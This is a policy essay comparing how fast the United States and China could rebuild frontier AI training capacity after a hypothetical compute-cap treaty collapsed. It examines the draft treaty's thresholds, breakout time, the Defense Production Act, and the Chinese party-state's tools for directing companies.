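# State Command over Industry and the Speed of AI Mobilization in the United States and China

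## What would a country have to rebuild after leaving a treaty that capped AI training?

The companies that train the most capable AI models are nearly all American or Chinese. Training these models takes thousands of specialized chips working together, which are expensive and hard to hide, so some researchers have proposed that the two governments limit it by treaty, as earlier treaties limited warships and missiles. Such a compute cap would limit the computing power ("compute") that anyone may use for one training run or hold in one place. No such treaty exists, but anyone designing one has to ask which country could train a frontier model, one as capable as the best in existence, first if the treaty collapsed. A common guess is the country whose government has more power to command companies, electric utilities and builders. Whether that guess is right depends first on what each country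 would have to rebuild.

### What a training run uses

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Developers do most of this in pre-training, using an enormous body of text and other data. They then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. They measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model, which is called inference, or train it further.

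AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs just under a thousand trillion operations a second at the standard precision. A frontier training run would take one H100 centuries, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. Fast cables have to join these chips into a single cluster because they must keep exchanging results. The same chips scattered over a hundred offices would be of little use. A cluster also needs a building with heavy cooling and as much electricity as a town, and software that splits up the work and keeps the run going when chips fail.

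The country would also need skilled people, who are scarce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with a core that probably numbers in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget.

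Frontier training capacity consists of chips, power, buildings, software and staff. Model weights are the easiest asset to keep because they fit on ordinary storage drives, and a state that saved its best model could build on it.

### What a cap would take away

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards AI smarter than humans at everything as a threat to human survival. Their paper includes a full draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and that is meant to last for decades if necessary. They concede that the political will for it is missing, but the draft is useful here because it includes numbers.

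The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or post-training an existing one with more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval. The 10²⁴ FLOP cap is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that used about three times as much compute. Existing models could stay in use.

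A second limit applies to hardware. Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size, running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. If inspections ended, a data center with 100,000 H100s running at the same efficiency could pass the treaty's ceiling in under three hours and reach a hundred times the ceiling in about twelve days.

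Those big data centers would mostly stay where they are, in private hands, running old models under supervision. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Operators would have to switch off any chips if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. Chip factories could keep producing only if inspectors could track each chip from fabrication to installation. The treaty's governing council could also limit annual output, expressly to stop any party from stockpiling chips for a quick exit.

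The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that pace, a party that secretly continued such research for three years would need about a twenty-seventh of the compute for the same result. That saving could matter more than any stock of hidden chips.

A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice. During that year it would, under supervision, either place its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under outside control or disable them. Other parties could still act against it afterwards, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

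This exit clause seems unlikely to work between the two main parties. The council supervising the handover would at first consist of only the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. If the two fell out, nobody would be left to collect the chips. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They also mention a stiffer option, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's clusters using switches installed inside them. How a state leaves therefore matters a great deal, because one that followed the rules would have almost no usable large clusters, while one that simply stopped complying would still have all of them.

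### Where US–China talks stood in December 2026

Diplomacy had produced nothing close to such a treaty. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. But ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Donald Trump was reluctant that month to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

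Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global rules for AI while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They planned to meet next in Miami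 in mid-December. None of these commitments limits how much compute either country may use, so the collapse of a cap remains hypothetical, several steps beyond anything under discussion.

### Breakout time

In arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need, once it stops complying with a limit, to reach the capability that the limit exists to prevent. The term became widely known through the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Negotiators limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, giving other governments time to notice and respond.

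A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, would design an AI pause the same way. It would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI, meaning systems that can improve themselves without human help or that enable attacks with biological weapons. The margin is wide because nobody can estimate the interval well. A pause designed to give three years might give only one, and a pause designed to give one year might give four months. Governments could lengthen the interval by reducing the number of chips anyone may hold or by deleting the most advanced models, and doing more of one would let them do less of the other. The proposal, which put self-improving AI only one or two years away at the current pace, leaned toward deleting the weights of several leading models. Even that would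 not set everyone back very far, since models whose weights were already public were six to eight months behind the best private ones.

Uranium enrichment is an imperfect analogy for AI training. Having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country enrich the other half, whereas a good AI model helps its developers build the next one, so the last stretch may go faster than the one before. Iran had no bomb when it signed, while the United States and China would enter an AI treaty already owning frontier models and huge numbers of chips. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, which is why Scher and colleagues resorted to counting operations. The computation needed to reach a given AI capability also falls threefold each year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does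 not.

A state that had actually lost its chips would have much more trouble replacing them than Iran would have replacing centrifuges. Several countries can supply centrifuge parts, but only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

In a race between two countries, the relevant breakout time is how long it takes to produce a new frontier model. That could be shorter or longer than the time it takes to reach the dangers addressed in the September proposal, depending on where the treaty set its cap.

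### Three starting positions

How much a country has to rebuild depends on what the treaty did with the chips, and three cases cover most of the range.

In the first case, the clusters stay in their data centers under monitoring. The buildings and power connections are still working because operators have kept running permitted models. The country would mostly need to reassemble research teams and update its training software. It might also have to do some rewiring, since the draft allows inspectors to slow the connections between chips so that a cluster can run models but not train large ones. Scher and colleagues accept that a state in this position might break out quickly, and rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter it. Breaking out would become harder over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a long treaty with tight limits on production would leave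 its members with old and failing hardware.

In the second case, the treaty has dispersed the chips by breaking up large clusters or moving them elsewhere, possibly to third countries that could confiscate them. A country that leaves has to get the chips back, then find data halls, cooling, network equipment and electricity for them. Other users may have taken over the old sites and their power. The ability to direct utilities and builders helps a government most in this case.

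In the third case, chips destroyed, the parties have scrapped their chips and halted production. Scher and colleagues judge, without a supporting calculation, that rebuilding might then take a decade or more if the supply chain were also gone. A government can order a working factory to make AI chips first, but if no factory is working, its orders to power companies and construction firms hardly matter.

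### The critical path

A simple formula connects these cases to the question of command:

*time to a new frontier model = decision time + the longest of (chips, power, buildings, software and staff) + training time*

Decision time runs from the collapse of the treaty until the government or the companies commit themselves. Work on the four middle items can then proceed in parallel, so only the slowest one adds to the total time. Engineers call the chain from the first step through the slowest one to the last the critical path. The formula is rough because the steps are not fully independent. For example, installers cannot mount chips until the hall has a roof. A country in a hurry could also start training on half its chips and accept a run about twice as long.

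Take a country with dispersed chips. All the figures in the table, in months, are invented for illustration.

| Step | No orders | Order to builders | Order to utilities | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chips | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Power | 14 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Buildings | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Software and staff | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Training | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **19** | **19** | **14** | **13** |

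The order to builders shortens construction by four months but doesn't shorten the total time, because the finished halls still lack electricity. The order to utilities shortens the power step by six months but the total by only five, because the buildings then take longest. When both orders are in force, the order to builders saves one more month. An observer who saw only the construction sites might think the government had greatly sped up the project in the second column, where the total time is unchanged.

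Nothing else runs alongside the decision or the training, so a month saved on either takes a month off the total in every column. If the same country had kept its chips in place, had power and buildings ready, and needed two months for software and staff, it would finish in seven months. Orders to utilities or builders could not shorten that, but the country could still save time by deciding faster, getting its researchers back to work sooner, or combining several companies' chips to shorten the training run.

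## What can the US government order companies to do?

To give orders like those to electric utilities and builders in the invented example above, an American president would turn first to the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. Three of the Act's seven original parts, or titles, survive. Under Title I, the president can require companies to fill defense orders before others and can control who receives scarce goods. Title III provides money for new production, and Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers, including one to demand information from companies.

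The Act defines national defense broadly, covering military and energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure. Presidents have used it for everything from missiles to baby formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that a wartime law has become an all-purpose way for presidents of both parties to subsidize industries they favor. The law professor Dan Farber (2026) jokes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that a truly socialist president should read the Act carefully. A project to train a frontier model for the military would easily fit the definition, but it is harder to say which orders the project could use.

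### Rated orders

A rated order is a contract that carries a government priority rating. A company that receives one generally has to accept it and delay unrated orders if necessary to meet the delivery date. Most ratings fall under the Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which has two levels, DO and DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and the Pentagon reserves DX for its most urgent programs.

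Ratings also travel down the supply chain. If the Pentagon gave an AI company a rated contract to build a training cluster, that company would put the rating on its orders for switchgear, and the switchgear maker would put it on its orders for copper. A single contract could therefore reach hundreds of firms.

The US government routinely requires companies to fill its orders ahead of other customers'. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these "rated" orders a year, and the government also rated vaccine contracts during the pandemic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes this power as well established, including for software and IT services.

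But a rating changes only the sequence of deliveries. Suppose a factory finishes four large transformers a month and has 96 on order. A data center that orders eight more would normally receive the last of them after 26 months. With a rated order, it could have all eight after about two months, but the 96 transformers ordered earlier would each arrive two months late. In practice it would save less time, because manufacturers design most large transformers for one site and can't simply hand over a half-built unit meant for another.

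A willing supplier may want a rated order, because the DPA protects companies from lawsuits over delays that result from obeying one. A manufacturer could therefore put off its other customers without paying them damages.

Companies can refuse some rated orders. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a supplier may refuse an order under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c) if the customer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item or service it doesn't supply. It may also refuse to sell things it makes or buys only for its own use, provided it has sold none in the past two years. A supplier that can't meet the requested date must offer the earliest date it can meet.

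### Compelled contracts and allocation

Title I also contains two stronger powers. The president may require any company capable of the work to accept and perform a contract. The president may allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense."

Officials used allocation during the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used allocation since then. The Trump and Biden administrations used the broader Title I powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the pandemic.

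The law lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The president must also find that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting that market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship."

The US government also has no office ready to ration AI hardware. In 2009 Congress created a committee to coordinate the DPA across the government and told the president to appoint an executive director. No president did, and Congress later dropped the requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handled much of the Act's pandemic use, conceded afterwards that it may have had too few trained staff. Deciding which companies must give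 up chips is harder than allocating masks to hospitals, and a new office would probably spend its first weeks hiring people and finding out who owns the chips.

Another limit in Title I is that the power to compel contracts excludes employment contracts. This matters a lot for AI because a president could order a company to do a job, but could not use the DPA to make any of the few hundred leading researchers work on it.

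### Transformers, turbines, chips and cloud capacity

Transformers and gas turbines are legally easy to prioritize. Manufacturers already sell them, so a rated order only has to put one buyer ahead of the others. The main obstacle is that American ratings don't bind factories abroad, and the United States imports many of its large transformers. Directing fuel to one customer also has a precedent. In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the DPA to make gas companies keep supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility close to bankruptcy that suppliers no longer trusted to pay.

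What the government can order companies to do with chips depends on who has them. A rated order could put one training project first in line for everything Nvidia ships. It would not bind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, though Nvidia could ask TSMC to change its schedule. If a treaty had dispersed the chips, they would belong to banks, universities and small cloud companies that bought them for their own use and have never sold any. Those owners could refuse an ordinary rated order. The government would then have to buy the chips at a price the owners accepted or resort to allocation, which no court has tested in a similar case.

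The government's power to order cloud capacity also depends on whether the company sells it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent out computing power, so a rated order would be for an existing service. An order for the use of 100,000 chips at once would displace many paying customers, and no government has tried anything on that scale, but the legal basis looks sound. A cluster that an AI company keeps for its own research seems to fall under the exception for things a company uses only itself. The Commerce Department could override that exception, but the company would then have good reason to go to court.

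### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The most direct attempt to use Title I against an AI company came in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company agreed to this by that Friday.

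Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought the Pentagon most likely wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions. If so, the government could argue that it was asking for an existing product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. The refusal rule gave Anthropic some protection because it covers a supplier's regular terms of sale, but only until the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could also use its allocation power, whose language about conditions is broad, instead of its priority power.

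Anthropic would probably have answered that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. On that view, the Pentagon would be demanding a new product. Some agencies believe the DPA lets them do that, but Baker argues Congress would have had to say so clearly. The Supreme Court had also grown skeptical of presidents who find sweeping powers in vague statutes, and had recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground.

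Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the question, thought neither side was sure to win. Rozenshtein leaned slightly toward the government because the allocation language is so broad.

The Pentagon would have had a weaker case if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in limits, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of services includes developing a critical technology. Anthropic could add a free-speech claim, arguing that choosing what a model will and won't do is a form of expression, which courts haven't settled. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the DPA.

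The Pentagon issued no DPA order that Friday. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps military contractors from using its products in their defense work. Anthropic sued, and in early rulings a federal judge in California blocked the measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Neither court had to rule on Title I, so its reach over AI models is as uncertain as before.

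The demand that matters most for a rebuild, an order to train a new frontier model, resembles the weaker one because the model doesn't exist yet. Because defiance is a crime, a company that wanted to resist would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. A lawsuit would lengthen the decision time in the formula above. But a dispute might never reach court. Baker notes that having such a power available is sometimes enough for the government to get a result through consultation, and by the time of Hegseth's threat, several of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

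### Seizing plants

None of these powers lets the government take over a company's data center and run it. President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills as steelworkers prepared to strike. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do this. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's authority must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to deal with strikes. After the ruling, the steelworkers struck for seven weeks.

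Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson reasoned that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's authorization, on uncertain ground when Congress has been silent, and weakest when acting against its wishes. A president can claim Congress's authorization for allocating chips under Title I, but not for sending officials to take over Microsoft's server halls without a statute.

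Congress could authorize seizures by statute, as it has before. The original Defense Production Act had a title on requisitioning property. Truman's lawyers called it too cumbersome for the steel crisis, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which is still in force, lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses an order for articles or materials for the armed forces. Nobody has tested whether a training run or the resulting model counts as an article.

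### Loans, purchases and shares

Title III lets the government support production financially. It can guarantee a bank's loan to a manufacturer, lend the money itself, buy goods, subsidize production or sign a purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy future output. A purchase commitment could persuade a transformer maker to add a production line that it would otherwise consider too risky. The new line would increase supply, which a rated order can't do, but it would take time to build and so would help only in a long rebuild. The money has to go to "domestic sources," meaning businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some cases, Britain or Australia.

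The sums are small by the standards of AI. The fund that pays for Title III may carry no more than $750 million of uncommitted money from one fiscal year to the next, excluding money Congress added during the year. At the 2025 price given above, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would buy 24,000 of them. A cluster of 100,000 would cost around $3 billion, not including the building. The cap prevents the government from saving up for an emergency, but Congress can still provide more money when one arrives. Of at least $13.1 billion that Congress has appropriated for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, $10 billion came in a single pandemic law. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, with large amounts for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

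The president also has to notify the responsible committees in Congress if loans or guarantees add up to more than $50 million. Purchases and subsidies need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million for any one industrial shortfall, but the president can waive the requirement in a national emergency, or to avert a shortage that would severely impair national defense. Presidents do this fairly often, as Biden did in February 2023 for several supply chains.

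Trump invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA) for energy repeatedly in 2026. In April he issued a series of energy determinations under Title III. One found that natural gas pipelines, processing, storage and liquefied gas capacity were essential to national defense. All of the determinations waived the usual requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September he let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain DPA energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). On October 22 he added oil production and refining in a memorandum that named no projects, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

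A president could declare AI data centers essential in the same way, within a day, but the declaration would not provide money or electricity. Biden made a Title III determination for transformers in June 2022, which did not by itself pay for any transformers. The experts who spoke to CBS News doubted that the October money would raise fuel output and lower prices as promised (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026)). Politics can also affect who gets paid. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money going to projects that Republicans favored, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

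The government has also recently begun buying shares in companies. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements in the United States, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, putting the Pentagon in line to become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite Title III, though the law doesn't mention equity. A month later, the government took about a tenth of Intel under a different law. Members of Congress have questioned the legal basis of the MP Materials deal, and in June 2026 a Senate defense panel proposed an oversight board, regular briefings and limits on direct equity investments, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

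Taking shares in companies is a poor way for a government to get them to act quickly. The government has to negotiate each stake, and a minority stake gives it influence but not the right to give orders. The money could help a supplier that is short of cash, such as a small maker of switchgear, but the hyperscalers, which build and run the largest cloud data centers, don't need it.

### Demanding information

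Under Title VII the president can require companies to hand over any information needed to administer the Act. The Biden administration applied this power to AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, their safety tests and who held the model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the draft treaty above. Republicans called the requirement overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

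Industry surveys are less controversial. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 organizations involved in 3D printing. Newsroom America lists the survey under the DPA. A rebuild would naturally start with an inventory of chips, spare transformers and half-finished data halls, because officials need to know what is available before they can prioritize one project over others. A treaty with inspections would already have produced much of the chip inventory.

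Title VII also allows competing companies to coordinate with some protection from antitrust law. The Act requires a finding before such talks begin, and Trump included one in a June 11, 2026 memorandum to Hegseth about munitions, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

### Buying in a hurry

When a company is willing, the government needs only a contract. Federal agencies normally have to let every qualified supplier compete for one, which can take many months. The law has exceptions for unusual and compelling urgency, for cases where only one supplier can do the job, and for keeping a supplier available in case of mobilization. An agency that relies on urgency must usually limit the contract to a year. It can also sign a short letter contract so that work starts before the two sides settle the price.

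The Pentagon can avoid most procurement rules by using an "other transaction agreement," a flexible type of contract for research and prototypes. If it held a competition for the prototype, it can usually give the same company the follow-on production work without a second competition. OpenAI received such an agreement, worth up to $200 million, in June 2025, and the government used others for pandemic vaccines. A frontier training run could plausibly count as a prototype, so contracting would not delay a rebuild for long.

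Funding might be an obstacle. Congress began fiscal year 2027 with a stopgap law that keeps agencies at the previous year's funding until December 11, 2026. Until then, the Pentagon can't use that money to start producing anything new or to begin a project that had no funding the year before (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Stopgaps are common, and if a treaty collapsed during one, officials would have to fit the training project into an existing program, find money left over from earlier laws, or wait for Congress.

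### When the DPA expires

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. The temporary parts were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the same stopgap law, which Trump signed on September 2, extended them to December 11. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) changes only the date. As of December 5, most of the government's power to command industry was due to expire in six days unless Congress extended it again.

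A lapse in the Defense Production Act would do less damage than it might seem. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The United States fought the Gulf War during the first, and President George H. W. Bush kept priority orders going under older laws, including the seizure provision in the Selective Service Act. The Act's rules on voluntary agreements between competitors and its protection from lawsuits never expire. Title I and Title III would lapse, though, and an unwilling company would have a new argument in court.

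The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. In June its text also appeared as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

| | Law in December 2026 | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a Title I order | "Necessary or appropriate" for national defense | "Necessary" |
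| Control of general civilian distribution | Findings on scarcity and hardship | The same findings, plus a declared emergency or disaster; one year, with up to 180 days more |
| Maximum fine for defying a Title I order | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Year-end cap on the fund | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Purchases and subsidies above the threshold | Act of Congress above $50 million, with waivers | Notice to Congress above $100 million, no waivers |
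| Government shareholding | Not mentioned | Less than 15% of a company |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

The new trigger for Title I has attracted the most attention. The president could act only in response to a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says this might limit all of Title I. But the bill adds the condition to a subsection that restricts only the president's power to control the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. Ordinary rated orders, such as one for eight transformers, would probably continue as before.

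The president would need to make the declaration before rationing chips across the economy, but could do so the same day an AI treaty with China collapsed. The one-year limit might matter more. A year would be long enough if the country's clusters were still in place, but finding chips, sites and power could easily take longer, and the president would then have to go back to Congress with a reason for the extension.

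## How does the Chinese party-state direct companies?

China's leaders direct companies mostly with powers they use in ordinary years, although the country also has a mobilization law. They appoint executives, steer loans, grant permits and call company bosses in for talks. They would not have to go back to a legislature for more time, as an American president might under the DPA. Scholars often call the Communist Party and the government together the party-state, because the Party supervises every part of the government.

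*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) sorts the party-state's tools for industry and technology into five channels containing 18 instruments. The study, written for the American research organization RAND, covers industries from batteries to aircraft. The last column of the table applies its scheme to rebuilding AI training capacity.

| Channel | Instruments | Possible use in a rebuild |
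|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | Subsidies, tax breaks, research support, government purchasing, talent programs | Paying for research and hardware |
| Financial | State shareholdings, directed credit, capital markets | Financing data centers and their suppliers |
| Real economy | Cheap land, power and other inputs; industrial parks; trade and foreign-investment rules | Providing sites and electricity, admitting or blocking foreign chips |
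| Party and companies | Privileges for state companies, Party units and regulation, support for chosen private firms | Instructing grid and telecom companies, putting pressure on AI companies |
| Overseas | Belt and Road projects, foreign lending, industrial parks abroad, technical standards | Little, except for computing sites abroad |

Officials often use several policy tools at once. A city that wants a data center may offer cheap land, a loan from a state bank and money from its own investment fund. DiPippo and colleagues judge that the system coordinates well when leaders set priorities but less well when ministries and cities carry them out.

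### State-owned companies

The Chinese state can direct a company most directly when it owns it. In July 2025 the central government supervised 100 large industrial groups through a holding agency, SASAC. State companies dominate electricity, heavy industry, transport and telecommunications.

The Party's personnel office, the Organization Department, chooses the heads of the largest state-owned groups, who are as much officials as executives. In November 2004 it moved the heads of three competing telephone companies into one another's jobs. Under a system that Xi introduced in 2016, a state company's Party secretary also chairs its board, so the person who receives the Party's instructions leads the board that has to act on them.

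If the leadership wanted an AI training site connected to the grid ahead of everything else, it could tell the chairman of State Grid, the company that runs most of China's electricity network, and he would pass the order to a provincial subsidiary. An American utility executive might object that state regulators or other customers stood in the way. The chairman of State Grid is less likely to object, because the party decides his next appointment.

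State companies also have experience building on a huge scale. China Tower, which owns the country's mobile phone masts, added 412,000 5G sites in 2024, and the state telecom companies run large data centers. But state companies are less efficient and less inventive than private firms. DiPippo and colleagues cite World Bank research in which state manufacturers' return on assets was almost nine percentage points lower than private manufacturers'.

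Beijing has therefore left AI mostly to private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, as it has electric cars, drones and biotechnology. In a rebuild, the leadership can command the companies that supply power and connections, but most of the people who know how to train a frontier model work elsewhere.

### Party units and golden shares

Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for a Party unit. A survey that DiPippo and colleagues cite found that about half of private firms had one by 2018. In a state company, the Party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private firm, the unit usually has no formal vote on business, but it gives officials a contact inside the company and a way to learn what managers are planning. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it has changed a decision.

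The state also buys small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares. A state-backed investor takes 1 or 2 percent of a company, or of the subsidiary that holds its license to publish online, and receives a board seat or a veto. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Weibo have all sold such stakes. The shares work better for blocking projects than for starting them, since a director with a veto can stop a product launch but can't make engineers train a better model.

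These quiet arrangements work because companies remember what happened to others that fell out with regulators, and so take an official's advice seriously even without a written order. In 2020, after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma publicly criticized financial regulators, the authorities halted the stock market listing of its sister company Ant Group and made Ant restructure. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the same campaign wrecked the private tutoring business, then worth tens of billions of dollars.

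### Loans, funds and unfunded orders

Chinese banks have lent more than ¥270 trillion, most of it from state-controlled banks. The central bank can steer some of this lending by refinancing loans for chosen purposes. Under a 2021 program for cutting carbon emissions, for example, a bank that lent ¥100 million to a qualifying project could borrow ¥60 million of it from the central bank at a low rate. In 2024 the central bank set up a similar ¥500 billion program for technology and new equipment. Regulators have also set banks quotas for lending to manufacturers.

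Directed credit works well for power lines and buildings but less well for research, because banks favor customers they already know and projects that can repay on schedule. Many successful private firms also finance their growth with profits and have little need for the loans.

Chinese governments make riskier investments through guidance funds. A government puts up part of the money and sets the priorities, and professional managers choose companies alongside private investors. China had fewer than 100 guidance funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 in 2024. By 2025 governments and investors had committed over ¥13 trillion, though the funds had invested only about half of it. The best known, a national chip fund called the Big Fund, raised ¥139 billion in its first round and ¥344 billion in its third.

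These funds have disappointed Beijing. Investigators found widespread corruption at the Big Fund in 2022. Local funds generally have to invest in their own area, even if the best company is in another province. More than half of them have made start-ups promise to buy back the fund's shares if they miss a revenue or listing target, which turns an investment into something close to a loan. In January 2026, China's economic planning agency (the NDRC) and three ministries issued stricter rules, with annual checks on where each fund invests.

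The government also has less to spend than it used to. Local governments earned a large part of their income by selling land to developers, and that income collapsed after Beijing restricted developers' borrowing in 2020. Direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have leveled off or fallen since peaking around 2022. China still spends heavily on industrial policy. DiPippo and colleagues cite one cautious estimate of 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019, compared with 0.39 percent in the United States. They also cite an International Monetary Fund estimate of about 4 percent for 2023, which puts a higher value on cheap land and credit.

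Researchers find that Beijing increasingly issues mandates. It tells public bodies to buy Chinese products, banks to lend and companies to adopt a technology, and leaves them to bear much of the cost. The researchers leave open whether this is more efficient or just produces "unfunded obligations". A mandate is quick to issue, which would help in a rebuild, but someone still has to pay factories for extra shifts. Chinese public bodies and state companies reportedly owed about ¥4.5 trillion in late payments in 2025, so suppliers might reasonably ask for payment in advance.

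### Planners and local officials

The NDRC has been central to this system since 2003. It drafts the five-year plans, sets the rules for electricity prices and controls some investment directly. Government-funded projects need approval from the NDRC or a local branch, as do private projects on a list of sensitive types, such as nuclear plants. Most other private projects only have to register locally, though a large data center also needs a review of its energy use. The commission can speed up these reviews for a favored project and write it into a plan, which helps its backers get land and loans.

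The party-state's instructions still have to pass through the provinces. On August 27, 2021, the NDRC told provinces to cancel discounted electricity for aluminum smelters. Shaanxi's provincial commission forwarded the notice three weeks later. An urgent order would presumably travel faster than this routine one, but local commissions answer mainly to their own provincial or city governments, which may want to protect their smelters.

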